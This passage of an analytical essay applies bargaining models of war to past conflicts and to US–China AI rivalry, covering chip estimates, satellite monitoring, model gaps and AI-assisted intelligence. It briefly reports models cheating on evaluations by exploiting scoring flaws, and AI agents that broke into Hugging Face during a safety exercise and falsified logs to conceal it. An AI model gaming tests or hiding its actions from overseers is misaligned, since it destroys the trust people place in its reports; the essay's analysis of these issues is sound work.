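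*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012) includes a model, written with Bas, in which one state gathers imperfect intelligence on a rival's progress towards nuclear weapons. The rival may finish earlier than expected, or changing estimates may lead to a series of crises. Some preventive wars in the model are mistakes. Agreements to give up the programme can also fail, because a state that has made more progress can ask for a better deal. Some states may therefore start a programme mainly to gain concessions for stopping it.

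### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States feared that Iraq was secretly rebuilding the nuclear programme it had pursued before 1991. The evidence was ambiguous, and Iraq might already have had a bomb by the time it became conclusive. After the invasion, American investigators found that Iraq had not restarted the programme, but on this account the decision to invade could still have been rational.

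Iraq could in principle have proved that it had no programme by opening everything to inspectors. But in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspection thorough enough to verify a deal may expose a state to attack. Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, each hold half of a prize, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. Neither wants to fight, because attacking yields an expected 0.4 and each already has 0.5. If inspectors checking B's compliance learn enough about its defences to raise A's chance of winning to 0.65, A expects 0.55 from attacking, which is more than it gets from peace.

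Saddam Hussein had grounds for this fear. American intelligence had used the United Nations inspections of the 1990s to learn about his security forces, and American and British aircraft bombed some of those forces' sites in December 1998. After his capture, he told American interrogators that he had not wanted Iran to see how weak Iraq was. Proof of weakness that might have satisfied the United States could have emboldened Iran, so Iraq had an ordinary incentive to bluff as well.

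In 2012 Coe explained the same war without assuming a mistake about the weapons. He argues that peace can be more expensive than war, and that it was for the United States and Iraq because of the continuing costs of arming. Powell had already described a state that might be able to deter its rival for ever, but only by spending so much that a single war looks cheaper. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war, or to some form of dictatorship.

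Reliable proof that Iraq had no nuclear programme would probably have prevented the invasion if Debs and Monteiro are right, but if Coe is right, the United States might still have tired of containing Saddam. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and had found no nuclear programme by the time the war began, which is hard to reconcile with a purely informational account. But a few months of inspections could not settle what Iraq might do once they ended, and Saddam could not make a credible promise about that.

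### Commitment problems in the laboratory

Historical cases rarely show what governments would have done if a promise had been enforceable, but researchers can change the conditions directly in a laboratory. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dustin Tingley had volunteers bargain for real money over how to divide a resource while their bargaining strength changed. He varied how likely the interaction was to continue.

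When power is shifting, the preventive-war model predicts that a longer future makes war more likely, because the rising side has more periods in which to exploit its strength. This contradicts the assumption, which people often make, that rivals behave better when they expect to meet again. In Fearon's condition, with p1 at 0.3, p2 at 0.8 and cB at 1, B attacks if δ is 0.9 but not if δ is 0.5. As the model predicts, Tingley's volunteers wasted more of the resource when continued play was more likely.

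The experiment shows that the mechanism can work among real people who know the rules and the odds, but not how often it works among governments. States can offer alliances, guarantees and transfers of territory that Tingley's volunteers could not, and they stand to lose much more by fighting.

### Which explanation covers more wars

Powell thinks political scientists have relied too heavily on private information to explain war, though he does not deny that it matters. Besides long wars, he points to the years before the Second World War. Britain and France were very unsure of Hitler's aims in the 1930s and made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning what he wanted should have led to a settlement. Instead, Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of his aims. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary,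 Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really meant to annex land in the east.

Powell accepts that a lack of information on Hitler's side could explain the events of 1939, since Hitler doubted that Britain would fight for Poland after it had given way over Czechoslovakia. But Powell finds Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940 much harder to explain this way, because Britain had by then been at war for months.

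Explanations based on commitment problems also have gaps. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state never wants war, since it gains by waiting. Yet they count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak and rising states that went to war. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that these theories do not meet Blainey's requirement that an explanation of war should also explain peace. If B attacks because it cannot trust A's promises, it is unclear why B should trust them after a few battles. In the simple model, war ends with one side taking everything for ever, but most wars end with both states surviving. Informational theories can explain why fighting leads to peace, because fighting reveals what each side was hiding.

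Taylor's claim about the wars of 1848–1918 may also be too strong. A leader who mentions a rival's growth has not necessarily gone to war because of it, and many large shifts in power have happened without war. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon cites, concludes that fear of decline rarely causes a war without other motives.

The origins of the First World War show how the two mechanisms can work together. German leaders feared that Russia would grow stronger, and a stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy in the Balkans. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fear of Russia's growth made German leaders willing to risk a war, and they underestimated that risk because they misjudged Russia's resolve. A convincing Russian warning in early July might have changed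 their minds, unless they had already concluded that a war with Russia, if it was coming, would be better fought in 1914 than in 1917.

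## What rivals know and hide about their strength in AI

Private information and shifting power could both matter as the United States and China compete to lead in building and using the most capable AI systems. To apply the bargaining model, one has to decide what the two sides would be dividing, what fighting would involve, and what each would need to know about the other.

### The prize and the ways of fighting for it

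The prize includes income from AI, influence over its rules, supplies of advanced chips, and any military advantage AI brings. Much of this is easy to divide. The United States can let China buy more chips or fewer, and both governments could accept limits on military uses. The lead in AI is harder to share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how AI far more capable than people could arise very quickly and give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. A deal would then depend on promises about how that state would use its advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) presents a signalling game in which the leading state privately knows whether it would respect its rival's sovereignty, and the rival must decide, before it finds out, whether to attack.

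Fighting could mean sabotaging the other side's data centres, blockading Taiwan, which supplies a large share of the world's advanced chips, or going to open war. The losses from these differ greatly, and so does the amount of disagreement needed to rule out a deal. If sabotage would cause combined losses of only 5% of the prize's value, a disagreement of six percentage points about its chance of success would be enough. If open war would cause combined losses greater than the value of the whole prize, no disagreement could be enough, because two estimates of the same chance cannot differ by more than 100 percentage points.

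Sabotage might also lead to war, and both countries have nuclear weapons. If sabotage carried a 10 per cent chance of a war costing the two sides twice the value of the prize, the expected combined cost would rise from 0.05 to 0.25 of that value.

The outcome of a war fought tomorrow would probably depend mostly on ships, missiles and allies, but AI matters more to the balance of power a few years from now. To judge that future balance, each government has to estimate how much computing power the other has, how well its researchers use it, how good its unreleased models are, and what its armed forces could do with them.

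### Counting chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026. It expects the American company Nvidia to sell 5.9 million, and Nvidia's chips are much faster. To compare them, Epoch AI converts both into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei adds less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Allowing for Epoch AI's margins of error, the share is at most 6 per cent.

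Epoch AI arrived at 1.5 million chips by tracing supplies of memory, the part Huawei has most trouble getting. It thinks there could be enough slower memory for 750,000 chips, enough foreign memory from old stockpiles and earlier smuggling for 430,000, enough fast Chinese-made memory for 240,000, and enough newly smuggled memory for 80,000.

An analyst who started from a different part could get a very different answer. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, could make tens of millions of Huawei's logic dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. A logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Each of Huawei's latest chips needs two, but it also needs the memory.

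Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 have varied about as widely. SemiAnalysis figures, repeated in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei still can't match Nvidia on AI chips, says CFR report*, put it at 200,000 to 300,000 high-end chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive assumption and called it double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make 800,000. Some of the difference may come from which chips each analyst counted, but an error of up to fourfold would be serious for an intelligence service. Here it hardly changes the comparison with Nvidia, because the Council calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

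Current output is also a poor guide to what China could make in a war. Analysts who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found logic dies from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI thinks that with only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. But Nvidia relies on TSMC too, so a blockade of Taiwan would hurt both sides, and nobody can infer the wartime ratio of the two companies' output from the peacetime one.

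### How much computing power China has

Chinese companies also buy foreign chips, smuggle them, and rent computing power in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up these sources.

| Source of computing power | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
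| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Computing power rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk gives the range for the total as a 90 per cent interval, but its ends are close to the sums of all the low figures and all the high ones. Errors in the individual figures should partly cancel out unless they all run in the same direction, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat smaller.

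Legal sales are the easiest to estimate because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Smuggling is much harder to estimate. News of one plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised ChinaTalk's middle estimate for 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million for everything smuggled through 2025. It compares customs records, among other methods. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

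A second ChinaTalk estimate, worked backwards from the computing China's AI companies would need for their models and customers, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring because the two analysts did not share their figures until they had finished, but the second analyst admits to a lot of guesswork and warns that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

Estimates of American computing power are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind's share of Google's chips in late 2025 was between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The difference of 1.5 million is more than half of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China.

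The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026) reports a Chinese think tank's estimate that big Chinese technology firms will spend about an eighth as much as American ones on capital investment in 2026. When the think tank included all AI-related spending, China's total was $220 billion, about a quarter of America's $840 billion.

### What satellites show

Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips give off a lot of heat. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, researchers look for cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite pictures. They count and measure the fans, compare them with the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and work out how much power the chips inside could use. They calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling for one Google building in Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two large fans each.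 A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure.

Epoch AI calculates that an estimate of a site's power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure 80 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 megawatts for the chips at one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, so the true figure is probably between about 120 and 240. An estimate can be far off if the analysts mistake one kind of cooling for another, as when they got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin.

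Analysts cannot tell from a building's electrical power which chips it contains, who uses them or what for. They usually infer the chips from the owner's recent purchases. For a larger Chinese site, in Ulanqab, Epoch AI estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents now and 388,000 by late 2027, but it lists both their owner and their user as "ByteDance (speculative)". In December 2026 the organisation's data covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 per cent. Smaller sites are easier to miss, and outsiders can check fewer permit documents in some countries than in the United States.

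### Algorithms and the DeepSeek surprise

Algorithms are harder to observe from outside than data centres, which have visible features such as cooling towers. Outsiders can read what a laboratory publishes and test the models it releases, but to guess how efficiently it trained them, they also need to know how much computing power it used. If a Chinese model performs surprisingly well, its makers may have found better methods or had more chips than anyone thought.

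This uncertainty was behind the argument over DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model rivalling the best American ones in January 2025. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes that DeepSeek claimed a training cost of just $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and the investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's Sputnik moment. But DeepSeek had explained in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. So the figure could be accurate and still mislead anyone who took it for the full cost of catching up.

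Chinese laboratories also learn from American ones, which makes their independent ability hard to judge. They can train models on the outputs of better ones (distillation), copy methods that others have already shown to work, read researchers' blog posts, or benefit from espionage. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from the Americans in these ways. So two governments could agree on how good China's models are today and still disagree about how good they would be after a break in relations.

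### Models that nobody outside can test

Laboratories finish models before they release them, and they never release some models. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in July, while a Chinese laboratory finishes an equally good one in July and releases it immediately. The public would see a tie, although the Americans had reached that level six months earlier. If laboratories changed how long they test models before release, the visible gap could shrink or grow without any change in the real one.

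Spies or official evaluators might get access to a model, but they could not always tell how capable it is. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*. It gives the model tasks that have taken skilled people from minutes to many hours, fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, and finds the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A ten-hour horizon means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself might take much less time.

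The result depends partly on how evaluators score attempts in which the model cheats, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. They could count such an attempt as a failure, exclude it, or count it as a success. There is a case for each, since a model that finds a flaw may still have been able to do the task. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at ten-hour tasks, and it succeeds without cheating in 40, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if evaluators exclude those attempts, and 70 per cent if they count them as successes. Its estimated time horizon could therefore be below or above ten hours. Two intelligence services with perfect copies of a rival's model could reach different estimates if they scored cheating differently.

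### How far behind Chinese models are

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026 fall between three and nine months, but they do not all measure the same thing. The usual method is to take the best Chinese model's test scores and find when American models first scored as well. Across dozens of tests, 80,000 Hours puts this lag at about six and a half months. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that an Epoch AI comparison between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gave six to seven months. It also reports a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include most leading Chinese ones, trailed the frontier by three to six months. It adds that tighter controls on chips and distillation could lengthen the gap to nine months.

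In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead in AI at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

Other figures compare scores directly. In the same month, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, the leading American model scored 65 in late November and the leading Chinese one 47, 28 per cent lower. The percentage gap depends heavily on how hard the tests are. If two models score 97 and 94 on a test that both have nearly mastered, one may still be far better at harder work. Artificial Analysis had also just changed its method in a way that slightly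 widened the gap.

A lag in months is easier to interpret, but it measures only how long China took to match an older American model. Neither government can tell from it how long China will take to match the current one.

Public opinion about the gap can change faster than these measurements do. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese advances had put more pressure on American companies. In September, the headline of ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) said that China was closing the gap. By the end of November, Tom's Hardware was reporting that Chinese models were falling behind.

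### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

Chinese companies gain customers and investors if people think their technology is good, and their government gains bargaining power if Washington thinks export controls have failed. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that Huawei has become increasingly public about its chip plans since 2025. Huawei says each new generation will roughly double the power of the last. Outsiders cannot check these plans, and sometimes they cannot check claims about existing products either. One estimate is that a new Huawei chip is 2.8 times as fast as a chip Nvidia designed for China, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* notes that nobody can verify this, because Nvidia's chip doesn't directly support the number format in the comparison. The food-delivery company Meituan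 claims to have trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible.

A country's rivals can also exaggerate its strength. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but it cannot turn the extra power into AI without enough advanced chips. Qian thinks that anxiety about losing a race leads Americans to seize on evidence that China is winning. If so, Americans would still overestimate China somewhat even if it stopped boasting. The overestimate also helps Americans who oppose regulation argue that any slowdown would let China win.

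Companies that boast about their products also have reasons to hide how they make them. A laboratory that admitted to using smuggled chips, or to distilling an American model, would help the Americans stop it. Something like this happened in 2026. After revelations about chip rentals, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting computing power in Asia to Chinese companies, and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. According to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese company Zhipu then reportedly delayed some releases because it had lost access to advanced chips.

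American companies also withhold information, even from people trying to inform the US government. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves firms based in China, and none would say. The US government may therefore know less than these companies do about Chinese use of American data centres.

A government that wants more bargaining power would like its rival to see its successes but not how it achieved them. The rival then has to judge whether the successes will last. If it attributes China's models to smuggled chips and copied methods, it will expect its lead to widen once it stops both. If China's engineers know they could manage without either, the two sides will disagree about how a long confrontation would go.

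### Whether a better model would win a war

Two governments could agree exactly about who has the better AI but disagree about how much it would help in a war. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance has a larger effect on who wins. For example, suppose the United States and China would have even odds in a war without AI, and each month of an American lead in AI adds a fixed amount to the American chance of winning.

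| | American belief | Chinese belief | Disagreement about the American chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| They disagree only about the lead | 9 months, 1 point each: 0.59 | 3 months, 1 point each: 0.53 | 0.06 |
| They disagree only about its value | 6 months, 5 points each: 0.80 | 6 months, 1 point each: 0.56 | 0.24 |
| They disagree about the lead and think it matters a lot | 9 months, 5 points each: 0.95 | 3 months, 5 points each: 0.65 | 0.30 |

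If a war would cost the two sides a combined 0.2 of the prize, the dispute over whether China is three or nine months behind still leaves room for a deal when both think a month is worth one percentage point, but not when both think it is worth five. In the case in the second row, no deal is possible even though the two governments agree completely about the models.

There is much less evidence about the military value of AI than about chips. Some of it comes from smaller wars. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how armies try out new AI-enabled weapons in combat in places such as Ukraine instead of on test ranges, so rivals can watch what works. But a drone's success at finding tanks in Ukraine is poor evidence of whether AI could find submarines in the Pacific. Neither the United States nor China has used its best systems against the other, and outsiders have as little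 evidence of how those systems would perform as Europeans had about Japan's army in 1904. Satellite photographs of a missile launcher cannot show that new software has made its missiles more accurate.

Experts with the same public facts reach different conclusions. Some analysts whose views appear in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* worry that AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate. Others are less worried. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) contains differing views on whether AI that matches people across most tasks would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons in more hands. This is the kind of disagreement that Kirshner thought sharing secrets could not remove,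 because nobody has yet fought a war that would settle it.

Governments may not have thought much about how much military advantage AI could bring. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that the argument that the United States must race to build superintelligence depends on states being well informed about the decisive military advantage it might bring. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests instead that policymakers are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash study when a state might be tempted to start such a war. If China came to believe that an American lead would be worth far more than Americans thought, the two sides would not be mutually optimistic, but China could still want to act before the lead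 grew.

If both governments doubt AI's military value, that shared belief may help keep the peace until one learns from a secret trial that its system can reliably track submarines.

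## How far AI-improved intelligence could prevent conflict over AI leadership

If two governments might fight because they misjudge each other's strength, AI that gave them better estimates could help keep the peace. This hope depends on five premises:

- A conflict over AI leadership would start because the two sides disagree about their relative strength.
- AI makes their estimates of that strength more accurate.
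- Both sides come to hold the same estimate, and each knows that the other holds it.
- Leaders hear what the analysts found, and act on it.
- Strength does not shift so fast that no deal could last.

The premises do not have to hold perfectly, because a deal only requires the remaining disagreement to be smaller than the combined cost of fighting.

### What the two sides would be fighting about

Suppose the American government puts its chance of winning a confrontation over AI at 0.8, while the Chinese government puts the American chance at 0.5. If the two would together lose 0.2 of the prize's value by fighting, the gap of 0.3 between their estimates is too large for a deal. Some of the gap may come from different beliefs about chips and unreleased models, which governments can investigate with spies and satellites. The rest may come from different beliefs about how much AI matters in war,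 on which there is much less evidence to find. If beliefs about chips and models account for 0.2 of the gap, intelligence that settled those facts would shrink it to 0.1 and make a deal possible. If they account for only 0.05, the same intelligence would leave a gap of 0.25, which is still too large for a deal.

How closely the two sides must agree on their chances of winning depends on what leaders think is at stake. In November 2026 President Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", using an abbreviation of "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026, citing CBS News). Suppose sabotage and retaliation would cost the two sides $200 billion between them. If the prize is worth $1 trillion, a deal is still possible when their estimates differ by up to 20 percentage points. If leaders think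 it is worth $10 trillion, the limit falls to 2 points, and few intelligence services could promise estimates that precise.

Americans describe the competition in different ways. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Both may be right, since a country can be years behind in chips and months behind in models. But the disagreement that matters here is about who would win a fight. Neither man was discussing that, so their remarks are only weak evidence of such disagreement.

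A conflict could also start between governments that agree on how strong each one is now, if one feared what the other would do with a larger lead later.

### Whether AI makes estimates more accurate

The best public evidence comes from forecasting competitions. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute asks language models and people for the probability of future events, so a model cannot have learned the answers in training. The institute uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

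In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Models had already overtaken the general public. If the trend continued, the institute expected the best models to match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a wide margin of error.

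Results from Metaculus, a forecasting website, were similar. Its professional forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems in its tournament for the second quarter of 2025. In its summer cup that year, where people and AI systems answered the same questions, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth.

The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool built on a language model that summarizes unclassified and commercially available material and answers questions about it. Osiris makes analysts faster, but its use doesn't show that their estimates of foreign weapons have improved.

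AI models that forecast public events well may not be as good at judging a rival's secrets. A model forecasting an election can draw on polls, earlier elections and thousands of news stories. The evidence about a rival's unreleased AI system may be only a few intercepted messages and a photograph of some cooling towers. A better reasoner can infer more from this evidence, but if a strong laboratory and a weak one would produce the same evidence, no reasoner can use it to tell which one the rival has.

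Developers also improve forecasting systems by checking old forecasts against results, which arrive within weeks or months for most public questions. But they may not learn the true quality of a secret Chinese model for decades, and they can't check a forecast of who would have won a war that never happened.

A rival laboratory may be trying to fool the forecaster, which voters answering election polls usually are not. Suppose 80 per cent of strong laboratories and 20 per cent of weak ones show some sign of success, such as a sudden rush to buy computing power. An analyst who thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be strong or weak should raise her probability that it is strong to 0.8 when she sees the sign. If weak laboratories then learn to fake it, so that 60 per cent of them show it, the correct probability falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 0.57, but an analyst who doesn't know about the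 faking will still say 0.8.

AI makes this kind of faking easier because it can produce convincing messages, documents and pictures in large numbers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns of a "fog of war machine", AI that could generate elaborate deceptions to hide a country's intentions or capabilities. Analysts can also use AI to spot forgeries, and it is hard to predict whether forgery or detection will improve faster.

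Governments could learn more about a rival's AI by stealing its models than by inferring their abilities from outside. A government that steals a model can test it directly, which gives much better evidence than counting cooling towers. Hendrycks and colleagues write that one unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. AI is also becoming good at breaking into computer systems. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA, citing Reuters. AI therefore seems likely to improve estimates of what a rival has built, but it will probably do less to improve estimates of how a war would go or how much a rival's leaders would endure to win it.

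More accurate intelligence still may not lower the risk of war. Balsgaard and Fey showed that a government whose estimates are right more often can become bold enough to demand too much.

### A private advantage or a shared estimate

A country that leads in AI will probably also lead in AI-assisted intelligence, so one side may get better intelligence first. Suppose governments A and B both think A has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, whatever the outcome. They can settle on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. Then A's new system correctly shows that A would win with probability 0.8. A now wants at least 0.7, but B still believes the odds are even and will concede no more than 0.6, so no share satisfies both. They could have settled if neither had made the discovery, or if both had, in which case A's share would have been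 between 0.7 and 0.9.

Telling B would be cheap talk, and handing over the evidence could expose A's sources. The United States managed something similar in 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric's speech ended the Soviet missile bluff. But Gilpatric was correcting a claim about Soviet missiles, and the Soviets already knew how many they had. It is harder to convince a rival that it has underestimated your own strength.

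Covert sabotage can create a disagreement where none existed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how hackers might quietly degrade a rival's training run. Training results are hard to predict, so the victim may blame bad luck for a disappointing model, or may not notice the fault. Suppose A thinks its new model gives it a 0.6 chance of winning, while B, which has secretly damaged the model, knows that A's chance is only 0.4 and its own is 0.6. The two sides' estimates of their own chances then add up to 1.2. B could correct A's mistake by admitting the sabotage, but A would then repair the damage.

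If both governments relied on similar AI models, they might make the same mistakes, some of which would not threaten peace. For example, if both models underrate A's navy and estimate A's chance of winning at 0.4 when it is really 0.5, A gets a worse deal than it could have had, but the two sides still agree. A shared mistake about the advantage of attacking first would be far more dangerous. In the earlier first-strike example, peace could hold if the attacker's chance of winning was 0.55, but not if it was 0.7. If the true figure is 0.55 but both models estimate it at 0.7, the two governments agree about everything, including who would win if either struck first, but their shared overestimate makes peace impossible.

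### Disclosure that a rival can check

AI could also help governments share information they would normally withhold. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Revelation* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study computer agents that can read each other's code and commit to revealing private information only if the other agent has committed to respond in a certain way.

In the earlier example of a secret war plan, B expected 0.6 from a surprise attack, but A would have offered it only 0.4 once A knew the plan. Suppose instead that B's agent releases the plan only after checking that A's agent has bound A to give B 0.7 if the plan is real. Both sides then do better than they would in a war fought with that plan. B gets 0.7 rather than 0.6, and A keeps 0.3 rather than 0.2 (taking A's cost of war as 0.1 too). DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that conditional disclosure can produce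 full cooperation in some cases where it would be impossible if the only option were to reveal everything unconditionally.

The difficulty is that a commitment binding A's agent may not bind A's government. The agent might keep its commitment while A's generals, having seen B's plan, move their troops. For the scheme to work between governments, B would have to verify either that the agent controls what A does with the information or that the plan never leaves the machine. No government has given a computer program that much authority over its army, and if one did, a rival could not easily confirm it.

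Hendrycks and colleagues make a more modest proposal, an AI inspector that would examine the code and commands at a data centre and report only whether the site was complying with an agreement. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible. The design addresses Coe and Vaynman's problem that inspectors may learn enough to help their own side attack, because a "yes" or "no" would reveal almost nothing about a site's defences.

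Both governments would have to trust the inspector, though, and each would worry that the other had tampered with it. It also could not check hidden sites. Verifying that B was not building a forbidden system might calm A's fear about the future, but it would not measure either side's strength, so they could still disagree about who would win a war today.

### The US–China AI dialogue

The United States and China discussed AI just before their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported. On 25 September, the White House announced both a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's government announced the same arrangements a day later but called the technology AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. Berkowitz's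 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November.

Experts who spoke to VOA expected the two governments to notify each other of dangerous incidents, not to share technology. One government might notify the other, for example, if an AI agent gained access to computers in the other country without permission. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who points out that neither government has a clear way to assure the other that such an intrusion is not a deliberate attack. Notices could prevent dangerous mistakes about intentions, but two governments could clear up every incident and still disagree about their relative strength.

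An assurance over a hotline is also cheap talk, because a government that had ordered an attack would call it an accident too. An innocent government could try to prove its innocence by handing over the agent's logs, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to conceal what they had done by falsifying logs. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on when to notify each other. Until companies have to report incidents, an American official answering the hotline might not know what had happened either.

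Bessent's plan came closest to a shared estimate. Early in November he said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. If both countries' evaluators scored tests the same way, they would have one less reason to disagree about how good a model is.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reports that Trump told NBC they both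 wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions.

The US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies three days before the meeting, a step that CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* describes as a test of the improved relations. Such rules also give Chinese companies more to hide. The talks have done little to produce a shared estimate of strength, although regular contact might make one easier to negotiate later.

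Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. If so, American optimism helped start the talks. A more accurate estimate could have made him less willing to approve them if it had shown a smaller lead.

### What reaches the leader

Even a perfect estimate is useless if the people who made it don't pass it on. In an early draft titled *War as an Internal Information Problem*, Davis (2021) models a leader who depends on an intelligence agency that wants war more than the leader does. The agency knows exactly how strong its own country is, but the leader knows only what the agency reports. To isolate this problem, Davis assumes that the rival state knows everything, which he admits is implausible.

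Country A has high, medium or no military capability. Suppose, for illustration, that its chance of winning a war is 0.75, 0.5 or 0 respectively, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. If A's leader knew the country's true capability, they would demand 0.85, 0.6 or 0.1 of the prize, the most the rival would accept in each case, and there would be no war.

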